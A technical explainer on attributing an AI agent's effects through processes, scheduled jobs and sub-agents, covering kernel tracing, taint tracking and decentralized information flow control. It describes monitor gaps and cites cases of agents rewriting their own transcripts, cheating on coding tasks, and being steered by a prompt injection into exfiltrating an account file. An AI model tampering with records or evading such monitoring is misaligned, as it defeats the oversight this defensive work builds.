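# Tracing an AI agent's effects through scripts, scheduled jobs and delegated work

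## What it takes to say that an agent caused something

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop that lets it call tools and act on the results. The software around the model, called the harness, runs that loop, passes on the tool calls and keeps the session's state. Most coding agents can use a command line, which lets them write a program, start it, and schedule it to run again next week without further help from the model. Provenance tracking means recording where the files, processes and messages on a computer came from. For agents, this includes recording which agent session caused an effect. Most of the methods are older than language models. Security researchers developed them to reconstruct break-ins and find leaks of confidential data.

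Suppose a user asks an agent for a weekly report. The agent writes a script, `report.sh`, and registers it with the scheduler, the system service that starts jobs at set times, and then its session ends. At night the scheduler runs the script, which calls an upload tool. The tool contacts a remote storage service, and the service deletes shared records that other people need. In the morning somebody wants to know whether the agent caused the deletion. The session log contains the script and the schedule, but it ends hours before the records were deleted.

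The set-up is an ordinary one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, surveyed five widely used agents and found scheduled execution in all of them, though only in partial or non-default form in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Six links lead from the agent to the deletion:

| Link | What happens | What crosses the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent to shell | The harness starts a shell to carry out the agent's tool call | A command |
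| 2. Shell to files | The shell writes `report.sh` and an entry in the user's job table | Text on disk |
| 3. Files to scheduled job | The scheduler reads the entry at night and starts a process that runs the script | Instructions read from disk |
| 4. Job to upload tool | The script starts the upload tool | Arguments and the finished report |
| 5. Upload tool to remote service | The tool sends a request over the network | The request and the user's credentials |
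| 6. Service to deletion | The service removes the shared records | A change in the service's own storage |

### The operating system underneath

A process is a running program with its own memory and process ID (PID). Processes start other processes, open files and use the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, the basic call for starting a process is fork. According to the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page, fork duplicates the calling process, the parent, to create a child with a new PID and copies of the parent's handles on open files. The child then usually replaces the copied program with a different one. Link 1 is one such event, with the harness as parent and the shell as child.

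At link 2 the shell writes files. The filesystem keeps an inode for each file, a metadata record that stays with the file when someone renames it. The inode records the file's owner, which for a new file is the user ID of the process that created it, according to the Linux manual's *INODE(7)* page. The agent's shell runs under the user's ID, so the inode of `report.sh` lists the user as owner, as it would if the user had typed the script by hand, and has no standard field for an agent.

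Cron, the common Linux scheduler, is a background service that loads each user's table of jobs, checks every minute whether any are due, and runs the due ones itself (Linux manual, *cron(8)*). Each job runs under the user who owns the table (Linux manual, *crontab(5)*). The process that runs `report.sh` at night therefore descends from cron, which normally starts with the machine, and carries the user's ID, so neither its parent process nor its owner identifies the agent.

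Several recent systems for tracking agents collect such events with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur, such as a fork or a file write. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent-Warden* that a verifier in the kernel analyses each program before it loads and rejects it if the verifier cannot establish, among other things, that the program's control flow is bounded and its memory accesses are valid. Logging inside the agent's own framework covers the tool calls that the framework handles, but Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) object in *AgentSight* that "a single shell command escapes their view". An eBPF program attached to kernel events can also record what the shell does next.

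### Descent, influence and authority

The question "Did the agent do it?" combines three separate questions: which processes descend from the agent, what its output influenced, and on whose authority it acted.

Descent means process lineage, the tree formed by which process started which. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a typical way to follow it. A monitor called Argus keeps a set of PIDs that begins with the agent's root process and its existing descendants, and adds a child whenever its parent is already in the set. The set includes the shell and everything the shell starts, but not the upload tool, because that tool descends from cron, which was never in the set. Lineage therefore does not connect the agent to the upload.

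Even within the process tree, a tracker has to record each process's parent at the fork, because Linux does not preserve that link after the parent exits. The orphaned process gets a new parent, either a designated ancestor (called a subreaper in the Linux manual's *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* page) or init, the first process on the machine. Li and colleagues ran into this with Claude Code when the harness reported that it had stopped a background task, but the process kept running as a child of init.

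Information flow gives the opposite answer for the upload tool. The agent wrote the lines of `report.sh`, the night job read and ran them, and the tool took its arguments from them. Cui and colleagues designed their monitor for paths like this one. It marks a file when a marked process writes to it, and marks a process when it reads a marked file. In one test, an unrelated polling service read an agent's file tens of seconds after the agent's main task had ended, and the monitor still connected the service to the agent. Zheng and colleagues use closeness in time as one of the signals that tie a model's response to system events, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. That window suits a shell command, but timing alone would miss both the polling service and a job that waits until night.

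A process can also descend from the agent without the agent influencing its output. For example, the agent's shell might start the standard `date` program to stamp the report, but the agent doesn't influence the time that `date` prints.

Authority belongs to a principal, which is a person, organisation or program in whose name something is done. As far as the operating system is concerned, the upload tool's principal is the user, since the job ran under the user's ID and the tool presented the user's credentials to the storage service. But the principal identified this way is almost always the user, so identifying it adds little information. Li and colleagues found that an agent has no principal of its own, so whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether the prompt came from the user, a tool result or a downloaded file. Sub-agents in their experiments inherited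 all of that authority. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside its workspace whenever its parent could, and only then. The delegation chain, the sequence of principals and agents through which a task and its authority passed, is more informative because an investigator can use it to compare what the user asked for, a weekly report, with what the upload tool had the power to do.

None of these answers settles blame. In one version of the night, `report.sh` told the upload tool to make the shared folder match the local one, and the service removed every record without a local copy. In another, the upload was harmless, and the service happened to delete the records under a retention rule that fell due after the request arrived. A cautious tracker counts everything a process does after receiving marked data as influenced by that data, so it would draw the same arrows for both versions.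 In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance for agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a log can record that a sub-agent produced a message, but "never that the outcome would have differed without it". They class claims of responsibility as inferences, which need support from a replay, a rerun with one element removed, or a comparable test.

Cheney (2010), in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, gives that test a mathematical form. In a structural causal model each variable has a function that computes its value from the variables it depends on. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, cuts it off from its former inputs, and leaves every other function alone. For the deletion, let S = 1 if the script asked for it, R = 1 if the retention rule was due, and D = 1 if the records disappear, with

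D := S ∨ R

where ∨ means "or". When S = 1 and R = 0, setting S to 0 turns D to 0, so the deletion depended on the script. When both are 1, setting S to 0 changes nothing, and neither does setting R to 0, so the simple test clears both of them even though the records are gone. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl framed their definition of actual cause, which Cheney brings to provenance graphs, partly to deal with such cases. But any test of this kind needs the function for D. A record of the six links supplies an arrow from the request to the deletion and leaves the function to be found out by experiment or by reading the service's code.

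Several parties could be to blame even when the harm depended on what the agent did. The user gave the agent broad credentials, the service's operator let one upload delete other people's records, and a stranger may have planted the instruction in a document the agent read. How the law divides responsibility among them is a separate question, and the record is only evidence for answering it.

### What each technique records

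Taint tracking marks data at a source and copies the mark to whatever a program computes from it. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, describe a taint policy as having rules for introducing, spreading and checking marks. In their small example, a program reads an input, doubles it to get x, adds 5 to get y, and jumps to the instruction at address y. The input is marked, so x is marked too, and so is y, because a sum is marked if either of its terms is. The check at the jump then halts the program. For `report.sh`, the source would be the agent's output, and the check would be at the upload request. A mark can include the name of its source, but it doesn't record how the data got from there to the marked value, a limitation that Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues (2021) note in *TRACE*. Following every instruction is also slow, and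 many trackers have difficulty with implicit flow, where data affects a result through the program's decisions without being copied.

Decentralized information flow control (DIFC) attaches a label, which is a set of tags, to each process, file and message. A tag might mean "this agent session may have influenced this". The user, or a monitor acting for the user, creates the tag and puts it on the agent's shell, and the system carries it to `report.sh` and on to the night job under fixed rules. DIFC is decentralized because any principal can create tags, and only a tag's creator decides who may remove it. A user can therefore track an agent without asking an administrator to define categories for the whole machine, and the agent cannot clear the tag by itself. The system stores each object's current label but not the history of how it got that label. It can also act on labels, for instance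 by blocking a process with the session's tag from writing to shared storage.

A provenance graph does keep the history. It represents processes, files and messages as points and the influence between them as arrows. *ContractWarden* (2026) describes the operating-system version as a graph of processes and kernel objects, with their interactions as directed edges. An investigator can trace backwards from the damage. King and Chen's tool BackTracker, described in *Backtracking Intrusions*, starts from a suspicious file and finds the files and processes that "could have affected" it. A similar search from the upload tool's network connection would lead back through the night job to `report.sh` and from there to the agent's shell. Each arrow in such a graph shows only that one thing could have affected another. Keeping the history also produces a lot of data. Irshad and colleagues cite a study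 in which audit logging easily produced gigabytes per host per day.

### Marking too much and too little

Trackers make two kinds of error. Schwartz and colleagues use "over-tainting" for marking things that the agent did not influence, and "under-tainting" for failing to mark things that it did influence. They call a tracker precise only if it makes neither error.

A small change in how the tracker treats the scheduler can replace one error with the other. Cron reads the job entry that the agent wrote. If a process is marked when it reads something the agent wrote, and children inherit their parent's mark, then cron is marked and so is every job it starts from then on, including other users' backups. Irshad and colleagues describe the general problem, known as dependence explosion, in which a cautious tracker treats each output of a long-running process as dependent on all the inputs before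 it. Exempting cron from the rule avoids the explosion and misses little in the example, because the night job is still marked when it opens `report.sh`. But if the agent had put the whole command into the job entry, the job would have no script to open and would run unmarked. To catch that case, the tracker would have to connect each job to its own entry.

Some over-tainting is deliberate. When a marked child process exits, Cui and colleagues' monitor also marks the parent, even if the parent used nothing the child produced. They accept these false links to keep track of short-lived helper processes. An investigator can discard a false link later, but a tool that blocks uploads based on the mark would stop legitimate work.

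### An honest kernel and an untrusted agent

All of this assumes that the system keeping the record is reliable. The usual approach is to trust the kernel but not the agent. Cui and colleagues trust the Linux kernel, the eBPF verifier and runtime, and the privileged program that loads the monitor, and they assume that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. They treat the agent's framework as untrusted because injected instructions or its own errors may lead it to do harmful things.

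There are good practical reasons not to let the agent keep the record. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that each stores its transcript in files on the user's machine. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, two of the three agents rewrote their own transcripts. When a session resumed, all three harnesses loaded a forged record as though it were a message from the user. Li and colleagues judge defences by the criteria James Anderson set out in 1972 for any mechanism that guards access: nothing can bypass it, the programs it governs cannot tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. A transcript that the agent can edit does not meet the second criterion.

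If the kernel is compromised, the record can be false as well as incomplete. A process with kernel privileges can suppress a fork event, strip the mark from an inode or put one on an unrelated file. Neither the presence nor the absence of a mark is then evidence of whether the agent was involved. Comparing parentage, file marks and user IDs does not help much, because all three come from the same kernel. Sending events to another machine as they occur protects only the part of the record that precedes the compromise.

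The assumption also doesn't extend beyond the user's computer. Links 1 to 4 run under one kernel on that computer. At link 5, that kernel can record that the upload tool opened a connection and sent data, but only the storage service's records can show what the service did with the request and under which account. Relying on those records means trusting a second operator.

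## Labelling an agent's work with decentralized information flow control

Somebody has to choose the tags and decide how they combine and who may remove them before a tag can pass from the agent's shell to `report.sh` and on to the night job. DIFC has exact rules for this. Most come from work on keeping data secret, and a few need adjusting for an investigator tracing where an effect came from.

### Lattices and owners

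The rules for combining labels go back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model, which orders labels by a relation ⊑, where L₁ ⊑ L₂ means that information may flow from something labelled L₁ to something labelled L₂. In a lattice, any two labels have a join, L₁ ⊔ L₂, the lowest label at or above both. Whatever a program computes from two inputs gets the join of their labels. When labels are sets of tags and every tag adds a restriction, ⊑ is the subset relation and the join is the union, so {u} ⊔ {a} = {u, a}. Labels can also list the people allowed to read a document, as in *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), and then the join is the intersection. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

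Because labels combine by union, a process that reads three files ends with the same label if it reads them in any order and any number of times. A tracker therefore needs only one small set per process or file.

In older, centralized systems, only a trusted "security officer" could create or remove tags, according to *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007). Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov lifted that restriction in 1997. In their labels, each restriction has an owner, who lists the allowed readers. For example, if a salary file has the label {employee: auditor; employer: auditor, manager}, only the auditor can read it, because only the auditor is on both lists. The employee can widen or drop the first list but can't change the second. The manager therefore gets access only if the employee agrees, and an outsider only if both the employee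 and the employer agree. Their approach led to Jif, a variant of Java that checks most flows before a program runs. Jif can track individual variables, but programmers have to rewrite their applications in it, so it isn't suitable for a shell script that an agent has just written.

### Flume's rules

Krohn and colleagues' system, Flume, applies decentralized labels to whole Linux processes, so it does not depend on the programming language. Each process p has two labels. Its secrecy label S_p contains a tag t if p may have seen data that carries t. Its integrity label I_p contains t only if every input to p had an endorsement for t, such as "certified by the vendor". Each file also has a secrecy label and an integrity label. The process that creates the file chooses them, and they never change.

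Two capabilities go with each tag. A process that owns t+ may add t to its labels, and a process that owns t− may remove t. The set O_p contains all the capabilities that p owns. The process that creates a tag owns both capabilities, and it can pass them on or, at creation, place one of them in a global set O that belongs to everybody. Let L be one of p's labels and L′ the value that p wants to give it. The change is safe if and only if

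{L′ − L}+ ∪ {L − L′}− ⊆ O_p

To change a label from L to L′, p needs t+ for each tag t it adds and t− for each tag t it removes. L′ − L contains the added tags, and {L′ − L}+ is the set of their plus capabilities. L − L′ contains the removed tags, and {L − L′}− is the set of their minus capabilities. Removing a tag from a secrecy label is declassification, and adding a tag to an integrity label is endorsement.

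For messages, let D_p be the set of tags for which p owns both capabilities. A message from p to another process q is safe if and only if

S_p − D_p ⊆ S_q ∪ D_q and I_q − D_q ⊆ I_p ∪ D_p

If neither process has such double privileges, this reduces to S_p ⊆ S_q and I_q ⊆ I_p, so the receiver must already have all the sender's secrecy tags, and the sender must have all the receiver's integrity tags. The D terms are included because a process with both t− and t+ could drop t, send its message and take t back, so Flume permits the message without those extra steps. Flume treats reading a file as a message from the file to the process, and writing as a message from the process to the file. It models the network as a process whose labels are always empty.

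### The weekly report in sets

Suppose the agent delegates the report's layout to a sub-agent, which saves it as `layout.txt`, and the night job also needs the user's private `sales.csv`. A monitor acting for the user creates three tags: u for anything that may depend on the private figures, a for anything the agent's session may have influenced, and b for anything the sub-agent may have influenced. It places u+, a+ and b+ in the global set and keeps u−, a− and b−. Krohn and colleagues call this pattern export protection, in which any process can add a tag to its label but only the monitor and its delegates can remove it.

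| Step | What happens | Secrecy label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user saves `sales.csv` | File: {u} |
| 2 | The agent's shell writes `report.sh` | File: {a} |
| 3 | The sub-agent, following the agent's instructions, writes `layout.txt` | File: {a, b} |
| 4 | The scheduler starts the night job | Job: { } |
| 5 | The job reads `report.sh` | Job: {a} |
| 6 | The job reads `layout.txt` | Job: {a, b} |
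| 7 | The job reads `sales.csv` | Job: {u, a, b} |
| 8 | The job hands the finished report to the upload tool | Tool: {u, a, b} |

At step 5 the job cannot open the script right away, because that would send a message from a file labelled {a} to a process labelled { }, and {a} is not a subset of { }. The job must first change its own label to {a}, which it may do because a+ is in the global set. After step 8 the tool tries to contact the storage service. The network's label is empty, so {u, a, b} − D must be empty too, where D is the tool's set of double privileges. The tool therefore needs u−, a− and b−. If the user gives it only u−, to release the sales figures, the upload still fails.

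A system for keeping secrets should behave this way, but for attribution the check is a hindrance because it would stop the harmless weekly report from ever leaving the machine. A tracker can compute labels as Flume does but drop the check, letting the request go out and logging {u, a, b} with it. Flume also fixes each file's label, so the agent's shell, labelled {a}, could not add a line to the user's existing job table if the table's label is empty. A tracker that has to work on an ordinary machine must let the table's label grow instead. The label ends at the network connection unless the remote service agrees to pass it on, which requires the signed records used for delegated work.

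### Attribution as an integrity question

Attribution is a question of integrity because it concerns what may already have influenced the data, whereas secrecy rules limit where data may go next. The tag *a* still spreads the way a secrecy tag does.

The two descriptions fit together exactly. Let v be an integrity tag that means "free of this agent's influence", and suppose every file has it at first. A process that reads files f and g can keep v only if both have it, so its integrity label is at most I_f ∩ I_g. Now count the tags that are missing. If T is the set of all tags,

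T − (I_f ∩ I_g) = (T − I_f) ∪ (T − I_g)

The set of lost integrity tags grows by union, just as the secrecy label does with a. A file has gained a exactly when it has lost v. Anyone may add a, and the monitor controls a−, whereas anyone may drop v, and the monitor controls v+. Krohn and colleagues call the second arrangement integrity protection.

The choice between a and v matters where the tracker has gaps. If a file from a USB stick has no label, a tracker that uses a will treat it as free of the agent's influence, while one that uses v will treat it as suspect. Similarly, an agent's file that leaves the machine and comes back over the network will look clean under a, but a process that reads it will lose v. The spreading tag therefore tends towards under-tainting and the lost tag towards over-tainting. But v scales badly, because a machine that has seen a thousand agent sessions would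 need a thousand such tags on every untouched file, and each new session would add one to all of them. Files that no agent has influenced need no spreading tags, so spreading tags are better for naming sessions. A single v-type tag ("no agent has touched this") can guard the few files where a gap would be dangerous.

### Requested changes and automatic ones

`report.sh` contains no command to change its label, so under Flume's rules it would fail at its first line unless whoever launched it had set the label in advance.

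LOMAC, a Linux extension that Timothy Fraser presented in 2000, changes labels automatically. It divides the machine into a high and a low integrity level. When a high-level process reads a low-level file, LOMAC permanently demotes the process to the low level, where it cannot modify high-level files. Fraser (2001), in *LOMAC*, concedes that the system cannot distinguish a program that still runs properly after reading low-integrity data from one that the data has compromised. A system that tracks influence has the same limitation. LOMAC also covers pipes, which shell scripts use to pass much of their data from one command to the next. In a September 2000 mailing-list post, *LWM*, Fraser confirmed that low-integrity data arriving through an unnamed pipe lowers the level of the process that reads it.

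Fraser designed LOMAC to load into standard Linux 2.2 kernels and work with existing applications, without site-specific configuration. It used 25 built-in rules to assign levels to files by path. Kim and colleagues apply the same automatic approach to agents. Their shell, FlowSh, keeps one label for a command and all the programs it starts, and raises that label with each file or network input that the monitor observes. Neither the agent nor the script has to handle labels.

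Flume requires processes to request label changes explicitly because automatic changes can leak information. Suppose a process regularly sends messages to an unlabelled one. If secret data automatically raises the sender's label, its messages stop arriving, and the receiver learns something from the silence without acquiring a tag. Krohn and Tromer's *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* argues that a system with automatic changes is inherently susceptible to such leaks. This objection has much less force against a tracker that only records. If labels block nothing and programs cannot read them, changing a label has no observable effect.

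Flume can run unmodified programs if a launcher gives them their labels beforehand. In Krohn and colleagues' main test, a wiki, the launcher started the process for each page view with a tag for the user and one for every group whose pages the user could read. A launcher for the night job would start it with {u, a, b}. But if the job failed at its first line, its error message would carry u and b, although the job had read neither the figures nor the layout. Labels that rise as a process reads suit unmodified scripts better, because nobody has to predict what the script will open, and its outputs carry fewer tags.

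### Asbestos and HiStar

Flume drew on two experimental operating systems. The first, Asbestos (2005), built decentralized tags into the kernel. Earlier systems with labels were mostly for military use, and an administrator assigned categories from a fixed set. Asbestos, which Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues described in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, let any process create a category and gave that process the right to declassify data in that category only.

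Asbestos also gives each process two labels. The send label records what has contaminated the process so far, and the receive label limits what it will accept. A message from P to Q arrives only if P's send label is within Q's receive label, and Q's send label then rises to the join of both send labels. A receive label could keep the agent's tag off the scheduler, but only by blocking the agent's job entry too. For long-running programs, Asbestos has a better remedy called the event process, an isolated compartment within a single process that has its own labels and private memory. A web server can handle each user in a separate event process, so that one user's data does not contaminate its dealings with the others. A scheduler built the same way could read each job entry in a separate event process, and the agent's tag would then reach only the agent's job.

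*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, by Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, introduced HiStar in 2006, replacing automatic label changes with explicit ones. A thread (one strand of execution within a process) must raise its own label before it reads more restricted data, and only the owner of a category can remove that category's taint. HiStar also has no superuser. An administrator can reclaim the storage used by a user's files but has no special right to untaint or read them. Under Flume, by contrast, an unconfined process with superuser rights can bypass the labels by accessing the underlying files directly, so an agent that can obtain those rights is outside the scheme.

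Zeldovich and colleagues' treatment of networks is a good model for agents. HiStar put one taint on everything that arrived from the internet and another on everything from a company's private network, and the kernel kept the two apart in all the programs that handled the data. Only the points of entry had to change. For an agent, the point of entry is where the harness passes the model's command to the shell. If the monitor attaches the agent's label there, the propagation rules carry it to `report.sh`, the job and the upload tool.

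### Costs and changes to programs

Krohn and colleagues measured Flume against plain Linux, and Zeldovich and colleagues did the same for HiStar:

| System and task | Linux | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flume: open an existing file | 3.2 µs | 110.3 µs |
| Flume: wiki pages read per second | 33.2 | 18.8 |
| Flume: wiki pages written per second | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| HiStar: start a small program with fork and exec | 0.18 ms | 1.35 ms |
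| HiStar: compile the HiStar kernel | 4.7 s | 6.2 s |
| HiStar: scan a 100 MB file for viruses | 18.7 s | 18.7 s |

Flume added between 35 and 286 microseconds to most of the system calls it intercepted, and the wiki read pages 43% more slowly and wrote them 34% more slowly. Flume and HiStar are both slow at opening files and starting programs, but neither slows long computations much. Shell scripts open many files and start many programs, so they are close to the worst case. Comparing sets accounts for little of the delay. Flume passes each request through a separate monitoring program outside the kernel, and a single page view caused 753 such requests. HiStar needs 317 system calls to start and finish a program where Linux needs 9, because it builds Unix processes out of simpler parts. A tracker inside the Linux kernel avoids both sources of delay, and these figures come from 2006 and 2007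 hardware, so they are a poor guide to how much such a tracker would slow programs down.

Flume and HiStar both required modest changes to existing programs. For the wiki, Krohn and colleagues altered about 1,000 of 91,000 lines and wrote a launcher of about 1,000 lines, but did not change the web server or the Python interpreter. A process confined by Flume must call spawn instead of fork. A Unix shell calls fork for nearly every command, so it would need adapting before it could run `report.sh`. Zeldovich and colleagues moved a shell, a compiler and many standard Unix tools to HiStar, often with little or no change to their code, but users have to adopt a new operating system to run them. In Asbestos, isolating users in the web server took about 6 KB of memory per stored session.

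### The unit of a tag

A tag has no built-in meaning, so a registry has to link it to what it represents. The designer decides whether a tag represents an agent, a session, a prompt or a task.

Using one tag per agent keeps labels short and lets an investigator determine whether the user's coding agent or some other program was involved. But after a few months of daily work, most of the user's files will have the tag, so an investigator will learn very little from finding it on another file.

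If each session has its own tag, the tag identifies a particular transcript, which is usually what the investigator needs next. HiStar's identifiers would last more than 60 years at a billion a second, so running out of tags is not a concern, but labels could grow too large. If session 50 edits a notes file that the previous 49 sessions have all edited, it picks up their tags and passes them on to everything it writes. Krohn and colleagues found that labels in their applications stayed below five tags, but those applications did not have agents rereading their own old work. In Asbestos, the time to compare two labels grows with the number of entries in the worst case. One way to limit the growth is to put only the latest session's tag on each file and record the links between sessions in a provenance graph, where an investigator can look up the earlier sessions.

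Giving each prompt its own tag adds little detail. The model normally still has the earlier prompts in its context when it answers a new one, so a cautious tracker must label the output after the third prompt {p₁, p₂, p₃}. The label {p₁, p₂} therefore shows only that a file was written before the third prompt, which a timestamp would also show. Task tags group work by the user's purpose across several sessions, which helps in comparing what the user wanted with what happened. However, someone has to declare where one task ends and the next begins, and the tags don't distinguish the agent from its sub-agents.

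One tag per session, with a separate tag for each sub-agent, is a sensible default for most purposes. The registry can store the prompts, the task and the model version under the session's tag, so they take up no room in the labels.

### Who may remove a tag

The agent should not own a−. Since a+ is in the global set, an agent's shell that also owned a− would have a in its set D. The shell's secrecy label is {a}, so S − D would be empty, and Flume's message rule would let the shell write to an unlabelled file without passing on the tag. `report.sh` would start without the tag, and so would everything derived from it. The Flume implementation requires a process to mark the channels on which it uses its privileges, but the agent could still mark the channel and drop the tag. Programs started with spawn also inherit the caller's capabilities by default, so the agent's scripts would own a− as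 well.

A more general argument follows from robust declassification, which Kim and colleagues describe as the rule that data may go to unauthorised readers only if no untrusted input influenced the decision to release it. Applied to attribution, the rule is that nothing tagged a may decide to remove a. Every decision the agent makes is tagged a by definition, so the agent may never remove the tag, however well it behaves. If it could, a prompt injection or a simple mistake would be enough to make it erase the evidence of that injection or mistake.

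In a decentralized system, the agent can create a sub-agent's tag b itself, but it then owns b− and can remove b from the label on `layout.txt`, leaving {a}. That label would still identify the session but not the sub-agent, so it is safer for the monitor to create both tags. Other recent designs for agents apply the same principle to rules. In *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can add restrictions but cannot weaken those it inherits. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets a parent agent tighten a sub-agent's policy but not relax it.

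That leaves the user, or a small program that the user trusts, to hold the right. The program should be small because the labels are reliable only if it works correctly. Zeldovich and colleagues ran a virus scanner of over 40,000 lines on private files, but gave the right to untaint its results to a 110-line wrapper, which a person can read in an afternoon. The right must also outlast the session. In Flume, a process's capabilities disappear when it exits unless it has stored them in a registry. If the harness created tag a and shut down in the afternoon without storing the capability, nobody could remove the tag that night, even to correct an obvious error.

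Such corrections are the best reason for removing an attribution tag. A process may have opened the agent's file and ignored it, and a user who has established this can clear the tag from its output. If the user instead reads `report.sh` line by line and approves it, the agent still wrote it, so removing a would make the record false. It is better to leave a in place and endorse the script with an integrity tag r, for "reviewed", whose r+ belongs to the user. The night job would then run a script labelled S = {a}, I = {r}, and an investigator could see both that the agent wrote it and that the user approved it. Removing tags for convenience, to let an upload through or make a log tidier, is one way the origin of work gets hidden.

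## Following child processes and the scripts an agent writes

Once the monitor has put the session's tag on the agent's shell, the tag has to reach every program the shell starts. Suppose the agent tests `report.sh` before scheduling it. It makes one tool call, `bash report.sh`, and the script starts ten programs in turn: nine that prepare the report, including `date`, `cut` and `sort`, and then the upload tool in a trial mode that only lists the changes it would make. How much of this is recorded depends on where the recorder is placed.

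| Where the recorder sits | What it records of the test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | A stated purpose, such as "test the report script" | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong |
| The harness's log | One command, its printed output and whether it succeeded | The ten programs, unless they print something |
| The model's network traffic | The response asking for the command, and the next request, which returns the output to the model | The ten programs and the files they use |
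| The kernel | The shell, the ten programs with their arguments, the files they open and the upload tool's connection | The prompt and the purpose |

One kind of record cannot replace another. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a declared shell command does not prove that the process ran, and that a process's connection to a server does not show which of the agent's actions requested it.

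### The agent's own account

The simplest way to learn where a command came from is to ask the model. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds instructions to the system prompt and extra required fields to each tool's description. For every argument of a tool call, the model must name the source, either the user's prompt or an earlier tool call, and state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs. Because the model's answers may be wrong, one check searches for each value in the raw text of earlier results from untrusted sources. This can catch a model that attributes an account number to the user's prompt when it came from an email. But the method covers only the arguments of the tool call itself. Here the only argument is `bash report.sh`, and the ten programs get their arguments from the script.

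In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that refuses to run a shell command unless the model gives a reason and picks one of seven types, such as "collect-info" or "change-state". The harness hashes the files in the workspace before and after the command, and records a contradiction if, for example, a command declared read-only changed a file. They tested two open-weight models on 206 coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The agents cheated in 49 runs, and the commands' effects contradicted the declared type in only 3 of them. The reasons the models gave disclosed the cheating in 44 of the 49, including those 3.

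The checker had little to check, because most of the cheating went through file-editing tools, for which the harness assigns the type itself. Still, nearly all the evidence of cheating came from what the models chose to write, and a model that wrote vaguer reasons would have left much less of it. The comparison also treats each command as a unit, so it would show that `bash report.sh` changed a file but not which of the ten programs changed it, and it would miss a temporary file that the script created and then deleted.

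### Harness hooks and application traces

Many harnesses offer hooks, points in the agent's loop where the harness runs an outside program and passes it a description of the event. *13 million tool calls* describes how Elastic, a search and security software company, used a 280-line script to log hook events from Cursor, a coding tool, on its developers' computers. In two months, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. Unlike user IDs, these logs show whether a person or an agent issued a command. They contain the command line, file path, tool name and session, but Elastic chose to leave out prompts, model responses and file contents. For the test of `report.sh`, they would show one shell command.

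Hook logs can also have gaps that nobody notices. By default, Cursor lets an action proceed if the hook program dies, and Elastic kept that setting so that a fault in the logger would lose a log entry rather than interrupt a developer's work. A hook script never runs if its path contains a space, and Cursor gives no warning. Developers with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and on a Mac they can edit the log before it leaves the machine. Elastic's remedy is to look for machines that remain active after their hook events stop.

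Claude Code has separate hooks for successful and failed tool calls. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) notes that a logger registered only for `PostToolUse`, the success event, never records a failed command, although a script may change several files before it fails. Registering the logger for both events fixes this. A recorder that intercepts shell commands misses the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which do not use the shell. For that reason, *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) combines a shell recorder with the agent's own event stream and with snapshots of the files before and after each run.

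Langfuse, a tracing platform for language-model applications, and OpenTelemetry, a widely used tracing standard, record operations as spans. A span has a start, an end and usually a parent span, but it exists only if a program contains code to produce it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a way to extend a trace into the shell. When trace propagation is on, the harness gives each shell command the identifier of the current span in a variable called `TRACEPARENT`. If the upload tool produces spans, they appear beneath the tool call in the trace, so the link doesn't have to be inferred. But `cut` and `sort` produce no spans. Someone also has to configure where the upload tool sends its spans, because Claude Code does not pass its own export settings to the programs it starts.

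Cui and colleagues ran Langfuse and their kernel monitor on the same workload. Langfuse recorded the prompts and model calls but no process creation or file operations, and the kernel monitor did the reverse. They note that Langfuse can connect separate programs if each one passes on the trace identifier. That condition is hard to meet for a script that an agent has just written using standard Unix tools.

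### How AgentSight joins the two views

AgentSight uses four steps to try to connect the actions requested in the model's traffic with the kernel events that show what happened.

AgentSight first has to read the traffic, which the harness encrypts. Zheng and colleagues attach eBPF probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the encryption library's functions for sending and receiving data. The probes copy outgoing text just before encryption and incoming text just after decryption, and a program outside the kernel reassembles responses that arrive in pieces. This works only if AgentSight can locate the two functions. Claude Code has the library built into its program file, so the current release of AgentSight searches that file. AgentSight cannot read Cursor's traffic with eBPF and relies on Cursor's session files instead, so its record of Cursor is only as reliable as those files.

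The next step is to build the process tree. Other probes report when processes start, load programs, open files or make connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events from the agent's process and its descendants. In the test, the tree has the harness at the top, the shell below it and the ten programs below the shell.

A matching engine then links each model response to later events, using three signals:

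- **Lineage:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the event occurs within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response.
- **Shared arguments:** a filename, web address or command in the response reappears in a system call.

The shell that runs `bash report.sh` matches its tool call on lineage, arguments and timing. The `sort` process that the script starts is harder to match. It descends from the agent, but its arguments come from the script, so they match the earlier response in which the model wrote `report.sh`. If `sort` starts two seconds into the run, it also falls outside the time window. Its lineage still links it to the right tool call through the shell.

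Finally, a second language model reads the linked record and judges whether anything looks wrong. In one case study, a project's README led the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent the machine's account file to an outside server. The engine condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack.

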